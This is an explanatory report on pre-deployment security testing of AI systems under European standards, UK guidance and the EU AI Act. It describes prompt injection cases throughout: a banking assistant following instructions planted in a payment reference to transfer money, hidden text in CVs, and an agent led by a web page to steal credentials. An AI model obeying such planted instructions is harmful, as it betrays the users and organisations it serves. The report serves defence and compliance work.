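# Security testing of AI systems before deployment, and the skills required of the organisations that build them

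## Security testing, prompt injection and who the duties fall on

Security testing of an AI system means checking whether an attacker can make it misbehave, leak information or fail. Companies have long tested ordinary software this way, but AI systems need extra tests because they have weaknesses that ordinary programs lack. An attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from, alter an image so that the model misreads it, or hide instructions in a document the model will read. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires systems it classes as high-risk to resist such attacks. European standards and a British code of practice add requirements for testing before release and for training the people who build and run AI systems.

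### Attacking the system and attacking with it

The phrase "testing before release" also covers a different exercise, capability evaluation, which measures what harm a model could do or help someone to do. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions such research, in which AI agents (models that take actions through software tools) made rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios. *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's cyber security agency (NCSC-NZ), starts from a similar finding that the most advanced models can discover vulnerabilities in software products.

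In both of those cases the model is the attacker, but in security testing, the subject here, it is the target. You can infer little about how well a model resists attack from how well it attacks, or the reverse. A small model that could never find a software flaw may still give a customer's data to anyone who words the request cleverly, and a model that is very good at hacking may be hard to fool. A successful attack on a more capable system is worse, though, because whoever takes control of the system can use all its capabilities.

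### Prompt injection and other adversarial inputs

In August 2023, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described a hypothetical attack in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*. A bank gives its account holders an assistant, built on a large language model (LLM), that can answer questions about their finances and carry out instructions. An attacker sends a customer a transaction with instructions for the assistant in the reference field, which normally holds something like an invoice number. When the customer later asks whether this month's spending is up, the assistant reads through the transactions, treats the planted text as an instruction and sends money to the attacker.

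The scenario was hypothetical, though David C added that early developers of such products had already seen attempts at this type of attack. A login check would not detect it, because the attacker never talks to the assistant and the assistant uses only permissions that the bank gave it.

This attack is called prompt injection. A draft European standard, prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), defines its direct and indirect forms. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, put the draft out for comment in May 2026. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the system crafted input that contains instructions, for instance by typing them into a chat window. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker embeds the instructions in data that the system processes later, such as a document, a web page or, at the bank, a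 payment reference. In both cases, the attacker aims to influence the system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use".

Nobody can judge whether a prompt injection succeeded without an account of what the system was for. If a bank never decided whether its assistant may pay a new payee without asking, and a tester gets it to do so, the bank can dispute what the result shows.

Indirect prompt injection becomes more important as companies connect models to more sources. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts warn that outside sources such as web search add text to an agent's prompt, which gives attackers a way to reach the agent.

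An older family of attacks makes a model misread its input. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that makes the system behave in a significantly different and unwanted way, such as an image with artificial noise that leads a recognition system to the wrong label. The bank's assistant, by contrast, reads the planted text correctly but follows the instructions in it. Some attacks fall between these two types. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) cites published work in which adding meaningless strings to a harmful request made a model comply where it had refused. "Adversarial input" is a convenient name for the whole range. The draft's testing chapter also includes separate tests for corrupted training data and for attempts to extract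 confidential material.

Many people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, complained about this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Willison (2024) reserves "jailbreaking" for attempts to get round the safety filters built into a model itself. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves his wording for prompt injection, which is an attack on an application and requires the application to join a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. A customer who coaxes the bank's assistant into writing something obscene has jailbroken it, which causes the bank some embarrassment. The planted payment reference is a prompt injection that steals the customer's money.

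Official documents use these terms more loosely. The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance on prompt risks, updated in March 2026, in one place describes jailbreaking as an attempt to gain access to a model's internal workings, but getting round a filter does not give anyone that access. prEN 18282's definition of direct injection does not require trusted and untrusted text to be mixed, so it probably also covers a jailbreak typed by an ordinary user. Anyone comparing two test reports should check which attacks each tester counted.

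### Why a database can keep data apart from instructions and a language model cannot

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, perhaps the best-understood flaw in web security. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A badly built website puts whatever a visitor types into a form straight into the text of a query. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then make the database reveal or change its contents. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they fix the structure of the query first and the visitor's text then goes into a slot reserved for data, where the database engine never interprets it as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this works because SQL, unlike natural language, has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data.

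Writing again in December 2025, David C warned fellow security specialists in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the analogy with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that an equally clean fix exists. A language model receives one continuous run of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the most likely next token. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". The bank's instructions to its assistant, the customer's question and the attacker's payment reference all arrive in that same run.

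Developers try to make models distinguish instructions from data. They train models to prioritise instructions over any text in the data that looks like one, mark off the data with labels, and run detectors over incoming text. David C regards all of these measures as an overlay on a technology that does not inherently make the distinction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly rates delimiters and role labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

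Pant and colleagues have tried to turn the point into a theorem. In the models they consider, each token becomes a list of numbers, its embedding, and the same token gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. The word "send" in the bank's instructions and the word "send" in the payment reference start out identical. Now suppose a detector sees one such representation and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

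½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the trusted and untrusted representations lie, from 0 when they have the same distribution to 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible detector still gets one guess in twenty wrong. The error vanishes only at exactly 1, and a shared vocabulary rules that out for single tokens.

A working model computes new representations that take the surrounding text into account. The argument matters more for these than for tokens taken singly, but it is weaker, because Pant and colleagues assume the overlap here instead of deriving it. They also define a property called semantic-faithful control, which requires a model's decisions to refuse a request or use a tool to depend on what untrusted text means and never on how it is encoded. They argue that training on a finite number of examples cannot certify this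 property for the endless ways of encoding one message. This argument seems right, but the property fits the bank example poorly. Pant and colleagues take "same meaning" to cover only differences of encoding, so an assistant that obeyed every planted order, however it was encoded, would satisfy the property. The bank attack is a violation only on a broader reading, under which an order in a payment reference adds nothing relevant to a question about monthly spending.

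The theorem is also only about perfect prevention. It does not establish how often a good defence fails, and a bank would want to know whether that is one time in ten or one time in a million.

Its exceptions may be the most useful part. Pant and colleagues exempt designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, that structurally block untrusted text from the computations that control the system's actions, or that use a program outside the model to decide whether an action may go ahead. The last design needs no new kind of model. The bank could have an ordinary program refuse any transfer to a payee whom the customer has not confirmed, and no wording in a payment reference would change that rule. Still, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a gap, because false data can do damage even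 when it contains no instructions. An assistant that ignored every planted instruction might still copy a false account number into a payment.

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers an LLM "inherently confusable" and advises its owners to make attacks less likely and less harmful instead of waiting for a fix. David C says only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, but firmly advises security teams to treat it as a residual risk, one that remains after every protection is in place. An LLM may be the wrong tool for an organisation that cannot tolerate that risk.

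The post briefly advises making developers aware of the problem, but most of its advice is about limiting what a model can do when an injection succeeds. One rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing information from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Applied strictly, this would prevent the bank's assistant from moving a customer's money while it was reading text from a stranger. The post also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

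David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. Better defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of data leaks.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard also disclaims any guarantee against all possible attacks and aims for an "appropriate" level of resilience. Passing a test under such a standard can show that a system reached a level set beforehand, but it doesn't guarantee that the system is immune to attack.

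### Laws, standards, codes and guidance

How strongly a duty to test binds a company depends on the kind of document that sets it out. The AI Act and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it in July 2026, are binding law, so companies within their scope must comply.

Harmonised standards supply technical detail for laws of this kind. According to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission asks one or more of the three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write the standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that uses the standard then has a "presumption of conformity" with the corresponding law. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that does not use it must show by other means that it complies.

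The first standard written to support the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, has now been through this procedure. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, records that its citation in the Official Journal takes effect on 14 October 2026. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is at an earlier stage. The German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists 15 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry, and the draft carries a warning that it may change without notice and should not be referred to as a European Standard. Its definitions are useful, but following them gives a company no presumption of conformity.

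A document can be a full European Standard and still give no such presumption. One example is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223. Its foreword lacks the special text that ETSI adds to harmonised standards, and the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own, but that deadline put no duty on companies that build AI.

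Organisations can commit to the practices in a voluntary code, while guidance is only advice. Guidance can also change quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that the NCSC's advice of 20 August 2026 on AI agents was interim and that formal guidance would replace it. But codes and guidance sometimes become formal standards. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a note from the British technology trade association techUK, traces EN 304 223 back to guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart CISA and to the UK government's voluntary code. ETSI first issued the requirements as a technical specification in April 2025, then as a European Standard eight months later. The requirements can also spread to outside suppliers, because EN 304 223 recommends that organisations check whether their suppliers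 adhere to it.

The verb in a standard's provision shows how binding it is. In its handbook for authors, ETSI reserves "shall" for provisions that users of the standard have to follow and "should" for those they are expected to follow "unless there is a strong reason for not doing so". "May" gives permission, and the drafting rules forbid "must". Under EN 304 223, for example, organisations that run AI systems shall adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and should ensure that they can restore a known good state. An organisation that skips the first does not conform to the standard, but it can skip the second if it has a strong reason. A "shall" binds only those who have undertaken to follow the standard or are required to by law or contract. ETSI does not use the word in its technical reports and guides, because they exist only to inform.

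### Developers, system operators, providers and deployers

ETSI and the AI Act assign responsibilities to roles with different names. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. EN 304 223 defines its own roles and explains how two of them relate to those in the Act.

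| Role in EN 304 223 | Who holds it | Counterpart in the AI Act, according to ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever creates or adapts an AI model or system | Can be a provider, when placing the system on the market or putting it into service |
| System operator | Whoever deploys a system in their infrastructure or maintains it | Can be a deployer, and also a provider after making changes to the system |
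| Data custodian | Whoever controls permissions for the data and its integrity | None stated |
| End-user | Employees and consumers who use the system | None stated |

The AI Act uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and distributors, among others, so the term is much broader than ETSI's "system operator".

Suppose that a software firm adapts an existing model and sells the bank a finished assistant. The firm is a developer under the ETSI standard and, if it sells under its own name, a provider under the Act. The bank, which installs and runs the assistant, is a system operator under the standard and a deployer under the Act. If the bank instead commissions the assistant and launches it under its own brand, the Act makes the bank a provider, even if its staff wrote none of the code. A bank that builds the assistant in-house is both developer and system operator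 under the standard and has the duties of both. The customer is an end-user. The bank is presumably also the data custodian for its payment records, although the text in the reference field comes from whoever sent the payment.

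## What the European baseline standard requires before release

If the bank and its software firm chose to follow EN 304 223, most of their testing duties would come from Principle 9, "Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation". Only two of its six provisions use "shall". Other parts of the standard add duties to design against attack, analyse threats and test again when a model changes. Most of this text comes from a British consultation, and respondents' objections partly explain why it prescribes so little.

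### From international guidelines to a European Standard

The NCSC and CISA guidelines behind the standard appeared in November 2023, and 19 international partners endorsed them. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), they were mainly for providers of AI systems that use a model hosted by an organisation or accessed through an external API (a connection that lets one program use another).

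In May 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed a voluntary code of practice, to be followed by a global standard at ETSI with matching wording. It took comments until 9 August. The *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the two-part plan, 80% agreed with it, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. Between 83% and 90% of those who answered supported each of the twelve draft principles, and 88% supported the one on testing.

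The plan was clearly popular with the people who chose to respond. The figures are weaker evidence of support among AI companies in general, and weaker still for continental Europe. Of the 72 organisations that gave the region of their headquarters, 54% were based in the UK and only 7%, or about five, were elsewhere in Europe, though some trade bodies answered for members in several countries.

Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, and other respondents wanted DSIT to work through other standards bodies as well. DSIT stayed with ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast.

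Standardisation was fast. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) came out on 31 January 2025, with a thirteenth principle on disposing of data and models. On 23 April, ETSI (2025) announced its technical specification, TS 104 223, which expands 13 principles into 72 "trackable principles". The text entered ETSI's approval procedure for European Standards on 8 September and was adopted on 8 December 2025. The finished standard also has 72 numbered provisions. In January 2026, Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news site, reported that the UK would soon update its Code to match. Principle 9 needs no update because its six provisions are already identical in the Code and the standard.

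### Testing before release and before deployment

The table lists the provisions of the ETSI standard that bear most directly on testing. The first six make up Principle 9.

| Provision | Who | Verb | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | shall | Test everything they release, as part of a security assessment |
| 5.2.5-2 | System operators | shall | Test before deployment, with developers' support |
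| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | should | Use independent security testers |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developers | should | Share findings with system operators |
| 5.2.5-4 | Developers | should | Check that outputs do not expose non-public parts of the model or its training data |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Developers | should | Check that outputs do not give operators or end-users unintended influence |
| 5.1.2-2 | Both | shall | Design systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failure |
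| 5.1.3-1 | Both | shall (analysis), should (its contents) | Analyse threats and manage risks |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developers, then operators | shall (telling), should (level of detail) | Pass on threats that developers cannot resolve |
| 5.2.3-3 | Both | shall | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | should | Repeat security testing after major updates |

Provision 5.2.5-1 applies to models, applications and whole systems, whether they go to a system operator or straight to end-users. It makes no exception for small models or low-risk uses, but the standard as a whole is not meant for academics who build systems only for research and will not deploy them. Under 5.2.5-1, a developer has to show only that a test took place. If the software firm tested its assistant, found that a planted payment reference could trigger a transfer and sold the product anyway,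 it would still have met this provision, though it would have breached others.

Provision 5.2.5-2 gives the bank a separate duty to test, so it cannot rely on the firm's results alone. This is sensible because the firm may have tested its assistant on a mock payment system, while the bank will connect it to real accounts. However, the provision requires "testing" without specifying "security", so a bank that had checked only speed and accuracy could claim to comply. The UK government described the same provision in its Code as a need for operators to conduct security testing, which is surely the intended meaning.

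The bank is supposed to have the developer's support, but the standard only recommends that the developer share its findings. A bank that wants to see the developer's test report is therefore safer requiring it in the contract. Using independent testers is also only a recommendation.

The two provisions on outputs concern what operators and end-users can get from a system. Provision 5.2.5-4.1, on "unintended influence over the system", is the closest that Principle 9 comes to prompt injection. It covers direct injection, in which a customer talks the assistant into ignoring its rules, because the customer is an end-user. It covers indirect injection less well, because a stranger who plants text in a payment reference may never use the assistant, and the provision does not mention outsiders.

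### Design, threat analysis and retesting

Provision 5.1.2-2 is the strongest of the supporting duties on paper. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs to cause errors or unintended outcomes. Both forms of prompt injection fit that definition, so developers and operators who follow the standard have to design for them. But they cannot promise that no attack will succeed, for the reasons David C gives. ETSI also accepts in Provision 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems whatever controls people apply. The word "withstand" in Provision 5.1.2-2 must therefore allow for some failures, but the standard does not specify how many.

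Threat modelling means working out how someone might attack a system. Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage the risks. They should review the analysis regularly and include attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning (corrupting the training data), model inversion (working back from a model's answers to sensitive information in its training data) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in that data). Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires a new analysis whenever someone adds or changes a setting that could create a security risk.

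Under 5.1.3-2, the developer shall tell the system operator about any threats it cannot resolve, and the operator shall tell end-users. The message should describe the risk, its possible impact and what to do about it. This partly makes up for the weak duty to share test findings, because the software firm may keep its test report private but must disclose any vulnerability it finds and cannot fix. According to David C, prompt injection is such a vulnerability in any assistant built on an LLM. The firm would therefore have to disclose it to the bank from the first day, and the bank would have to tell its customers.

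The standard places a firmer duty to retest on the organisations that use a model than on the company that supplies it, although the users know least about what changed. When the supplier brings out a major new version, it *should* test the model's security again under 5.4.1-2. The software firm and the bank *shall* re-run evaluations on the new version under 5.2.3-3 if they intend to use it. On a strict reading, every new version is a release and falls under the "shall" of 5.2.5-1, but that would leave 5.4.1-2 with little effect. The standard also does not define a "major" update.

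### Indirect prompt injection and the missing pass mark

The standard mentions indirect prompt injection once, in the introduction, as one of the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software, and none of its 72 provisions mentions it. Poisoning, another risk on that list, appears in five provisions, one each on threat modelling, API controls and log analysis, and two on documenting training data. A careful reader will include indirect injection in threat modelling, because the examples in that provision are open-ended and the standard defines adversarial attacks broadly. A company that works through the provisions as a checklist could easily miss it.

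The standard also sets no test method. It does not specify how many attacks to try, whether to adapt them to the system's defences, or which of the system's inputs to cover. It mentions neither red teaming nor penetration testing, the established practice of hiring people to break into a system. It sets no acceptance criterion, which is the result a system must reach to pass.

A firm selling a banking assistant could meet 5.2.5-1 by typing only twenty well-known attacks into the chat window. Another could pay a skilled team to spend a month attacking every channel through which text can reach the model, including payment references. Both could truthfully report that they tested their product as part of a security assessment, so a buyer who knows only that each firm meets 5.2.5-1 can't tell which product was tested more thoroughly.

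This is defensible because the same provisions have to suit chatbots, fraud detectors and image classifiers, and no single test or threshold would fit them all. ETSI calls the document a baseline, which can leave methods to other documents. How well systems are tested then depends heavily on what those documents contain.

### The implementation guide

The first of them also began in Britain, as John Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned from the IT company Kainos. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft. ETSI adapted the guide into a technical report, TR 104 128, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems*, and published it in May 2025, seven months before the finished standard.

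The guide goes through the provisions one by one and gives example measures for four imagined cases: a chatbot built on another company's LLM, a fraud detection system, a company that offers its own LLM to others, and a small organisation that develops an openly available one. In the chatbot case, the developer has identified a risk of indirect prompt injection from PDF files that users upload. The guide suggests focusing the security assessment on that risk and including it in the annual penetration test. It also recommends the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, a security organisation's list of common weaknesses.

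This example follows ETSI's advice that organisations base the scope of testing on the threats in their threat model, a rule that the standard itself does not include. Testing of the fraud detection system would cover evasion attacks, in which criminals shape their transactions so that the model classifies them as normal. The LLM company would test for jailbreaking, model extraction and memorised training data. The small organisation, with less money, might combine some internal red teaming with help from experts in the open-source community.

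Some of the examples show what useful compliance could look like. To share findings under 5.2.5-3, the fraud system's developer tells operators that the model catches fewer evasion attacks when a transaction involves a vendor the customer has already used. Operators can then, for instance, check such payments another way. The same developer replaces exact fraud scores with broad risk categories to make reverse engineering harder. When the developer of a chatbot that summarises documents cannot rule out indirect injection, it tells the operator, who can add checks on incoming PDFs.

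The guide also rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot used in recruitment but a low one for a chatbot that summarises internal documents. An applicant has an obvious reason to plant instructions in a CV, whereas outsiders have less chance to write a company's internal documents. By the same logic, the risk for the bank's assistant should be rated high, because it reads text from anyone who sends a payment.

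Elsewhere the guide's advice is weaker than the provision it explains. Provision 5.2.3-3 requires organisations to re-run evaluations, but the chatbot example allows them to consult external evaluations instead, which is not the same as re-running them. Under 5.2.5-4.1 the guide lists controls such as input limits and guardrails (rules that restrict what a model may do), but gives no way to evaluate whether they work. Its definition of prompt injection covers any use of prompts that produces unintended or harmful output, so it also includes ordinary jailbreaks.

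No example in the guide includes a pass mark. The guide says tests should help ensure that a new LLM is of "acceptable quality and security", but leaves the organisation to decide what is acceptable. For more on method, it refers readers to ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024), another non-binding technical report.

### The conformity document

The guide expressly excludes how to verify that an organisation has met a provision. In the British version, Sotiropoulos explained that this is because standards bodies have a separate process for writing conformity assessment specifications, and the assurance and certification industry has a part to play. ETSI's specification for this purpose is TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)*, which the ETSI standard describes as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the provisions. In January 2026, a month after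 the standard cited TS 104 216, Wired-Gov reported that it was still in development.

TS 104 216 is the natural place for a shared method, and perhaps for criteria that would distinguish the month of skilled attacks from the twenty typed prompts. But EN 304 223 lists it, like the guide, as an informative reference, so organisations can conform to the standard without following either document. Strict criteria in TS 104 216 would therefore not make EN 304 223 stricter unless ETSI revised the standard, though a customer or regulator could require both.

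ETSI has also announced a report, TR 104 159, on applying the standard to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. The announced subjects are deepfakes, misinformation and disinformation, confidentiality, and copyright and other intellectual property. Prompt injection is not listed, though the report could cover it under confidentiality.

### What respondents objected to, and what the government replied

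The 2024 draft of the Code contained more on testing than the final version. Some respondents objected that provision 9.2 and its three sub-provisions were too prescriptive, especially as there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. The UK government reduced these four provisions to two, one on testing by operators and one on independent testers. It also dropped provision 9.3 as too high-level and added the two provisions on outputs at the suggestion of other respondents.

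The objection about red teaming does not justify omitting a test method altogether, although it is hard to require a practice when nobody agrees on what it involves. DSIT could have required organisations to test against the threats in their own threat model, which needs no international framework and is what the guide now advises.

Other respondents wanted more detail. Of 107 respondents, 45% said the actions in the Code were detailed enough to improve security, 32% said they were not and 23% did not know. The government described this as a majority in favour, although it was less than half. Even among those who answered yes and explained their answer, the most common comment was a request for more detail or guidance. The government put the additional detail and examples in the implementation guide, which organisations do not have to follow, because it did not want the Code to be prescriptive.

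Cost was another concern. Of 65 organisations that answered, 62% expected financial or other effects from adopting the requirements and 15% expected none, though very few supplied figures. Some also doubted that they could find people with the right expertise. The government replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security. That may well be true for a bank, but an organisation pays for security every year and may never suffer the attack, so the comparison depends on how much the requirements reduce the chance of one. Neither side estimated that reduction. The government also argued that companies could use compliance to stand out from competitors, but this depends on customers being able to check it, which is another reason a conformity document is needed.

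A minority wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once. The government declined, citing broad support for its two-part plan, and said its priority was the global standard. It told those who asked for a certification scheme that it was still talking to the certification industry.

EN 304 223 is voluntary, like the Code, unless a law or a contract invokes it. For a company like the bank, a contract is more likely to do so. Provision 5.1.2-7 requires due diligence on suppliers and recommends checking that they follow the standard. The guide suggests asking cloud and model suppliers for evidence. If the bank writes EN 304 223 into its contract with the software firm, the firm must do everything marked "shall", including a security test before release. The bank would have to ask separately for a copy of the test report, a test of planted payment references and a maximum attack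 success rate.

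## What EU law requires before an AI system is sold or used

Unlike EN 304 223, the AI Act is compulsory, but its testing duties are narrower, covering only providers of high-risk AI systems and providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because in July 2026 the European Union postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Which systems are high-risk

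A system can be high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and the product already needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. A system can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include school admissions, recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement.

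The bank's payment assistant fits neither description. A system that the bank used to score loan applicants would be high-risk, and so would software that screens job applications. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through a recruitment system with the developers and compliance staff of a partner bank. In their example, another company's LLM helps to read CVs, score applicants against the job description and draw up a shortlist, and human recruiters make the final decision. An applicant could attack this system much as the stranger attacked the payment assistant, by hiding instructions to the model in the CV in white text that recruiters won't notice.

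*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that draft guidelines published by the European Commission in May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company that advertises its office assistant as good at sorting job applications could not avoid the high-risk rules by excluding that use in its terms of service.

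### Testing against thresholds fixed in advance

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. As part of this process, the provider must test the system before placing it on the market or putting it into service, and also during development as appropriate. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendments left this duty unchanged.

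The duty to test an AI system's security comes from Article 9(6) of the AI Act. Although Article 9 does not mention attackers, paragraph 6 requires testing to ensure that the system meets all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15.

Paragraph 8 adds an acceptance criterion, which EN 304 223 lacks. The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's intended purpose. For the CV screener, the metric might be how often instructions planted in a CV move the applicant up the shortlist, and the threshold would be the highest rate the provider will accept. A probabilistic threshold suits language models because they can give different answers to the same input.

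The Act sets no numerical thresholds, so a provider can choose a lax one and pass its own test. Two other rules limit this freedom a little. The risk that remains after all protections must be acceptable, and the provider must write technical documentation demonstrating compliance before the system goes on sale. An authority that later reads the documentation can ask why the provider accepted a threshold that lets, for example, one in five planted instructions work.

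Article 13 entitles deployers to part of this information. The instructions for use must state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, along with known circumstances that could affect that level. This requirement is binding, unlike ETSI's recommendation to share findings, but it does not extend to the test report.

A firm that builds its screener on another company's model also needs that company's help to test it properly. Punzi and colleagues note that the firm has to show that the finished system complies, while the model's supplier holds much of the technical evidence. Article 25 requires the firm and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs. If someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, Article 25 also requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one, unless the original provider has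 clearly ruled out high-risk use. Under the July amendments, this cooperation includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving targeted access for testing. Breaching either the duty to agree terms in writing or the duty to cooperate can now lead to fines.

Deployers have no comparable duty to test. They must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use, whereas EN 304 223 requires system operators to test before deployment. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that deployers of AI agents have such light duties, because the deployer decides which tools and permissions an agent gets. The same concern applies to the CV screener. If the bank connects the screener to its personnel database, a successful injection can do harm that the provider's tests did not cover.

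### Resilience to attack

Article 15(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. The technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, they must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and deal with the attacks in this table.

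| Item in Article 15(5) | What it means | Example for a CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data | Someone plants false hiring records in the data |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating pre-trained components used in training | A downloaded component contains a hidden trigger |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | An applicant alters a CV so that the model misjudges it |
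| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting information about the model or its training data | A user gets the system to reveal other people's CVs |
| Model flaws | The Act does not explain | Open to argument |

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets this as a slightly lower standard for security, perhaps because providers have less control over attackers than over their own mistakes. The paper adds that complex models cannot be fully resistant to attacks, since nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to defences. Under Article 8, the required level of resilience also depends on the state of the art, so a defence that is appropriate in 2027 may be inadequate by 2030.

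They also argue that the provider should assess each component separately and combine the results. This could be misleading for prompt injection, because the damage depends on how the model and its tools work together. A model that follows one planted instruction in a hundred may be tolerable if it can only rank CVs, but much less so if it can also send emails. A provider would also need to test the whole system.

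The Act gives little guidance on how to measure cybersecurity. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not mention cybersecurity. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) found that even the robustness provisions are "insufficiently specified", and that it was uncertain how much detail the European standards would add.

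### Does the list cover prompt injection?

Article 15(5) does not mention prompt injection. The closest item is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. It is debatable whether a model that follows a planted instruction has made a mistake in this sense.

On a narrow reading, the term "adversarial example" does not cover an instruction in a CV that a model follows. The term usually refers to an input that makes a model misread it, but here the model has read the text correctly and is following instructions, as its developers trained it to do.

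Gardhouse and colleagues raise a different objection, that the list is "not well-suited to AI agents" because its items concern tampering with data, models or inputs at specific points. A hijacked agent may instead pursue a malicious plan over a long period, or combine steps that each look innocent. This criticism of the list is fair, but it applies less to prompt injection, because a planted instruction is an input at a specific point even if the harm comes many steps later. In one of their examples, hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code. They also accept that Article 15 as a whole is broad enough to cover many forms of manipulation.

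The best contrary reading comes from Nolte and colleagues, who treat the list as non-exhaustive, place jailbreaks under cybersecurity, and interpret "model flaws" as flaws that let an attacker exploit a weakness specific to AI. They suggest identifying such a weakness by imagining the same system with an ordinary rule-based program in place of the AI model. If the weakness disappears, it is specific to AI. Applied to the CV screener, this test separates two tricks that look alike on the page. Hidden keywords would also work on a simple program that counts keywords, so that weakness is not specific to AI. A hidden sentence telling the system to rank the applicant first would have no effect on a rule-based program, so the weakness it exploits is specific to AI and falls within their reading of "model flaws".

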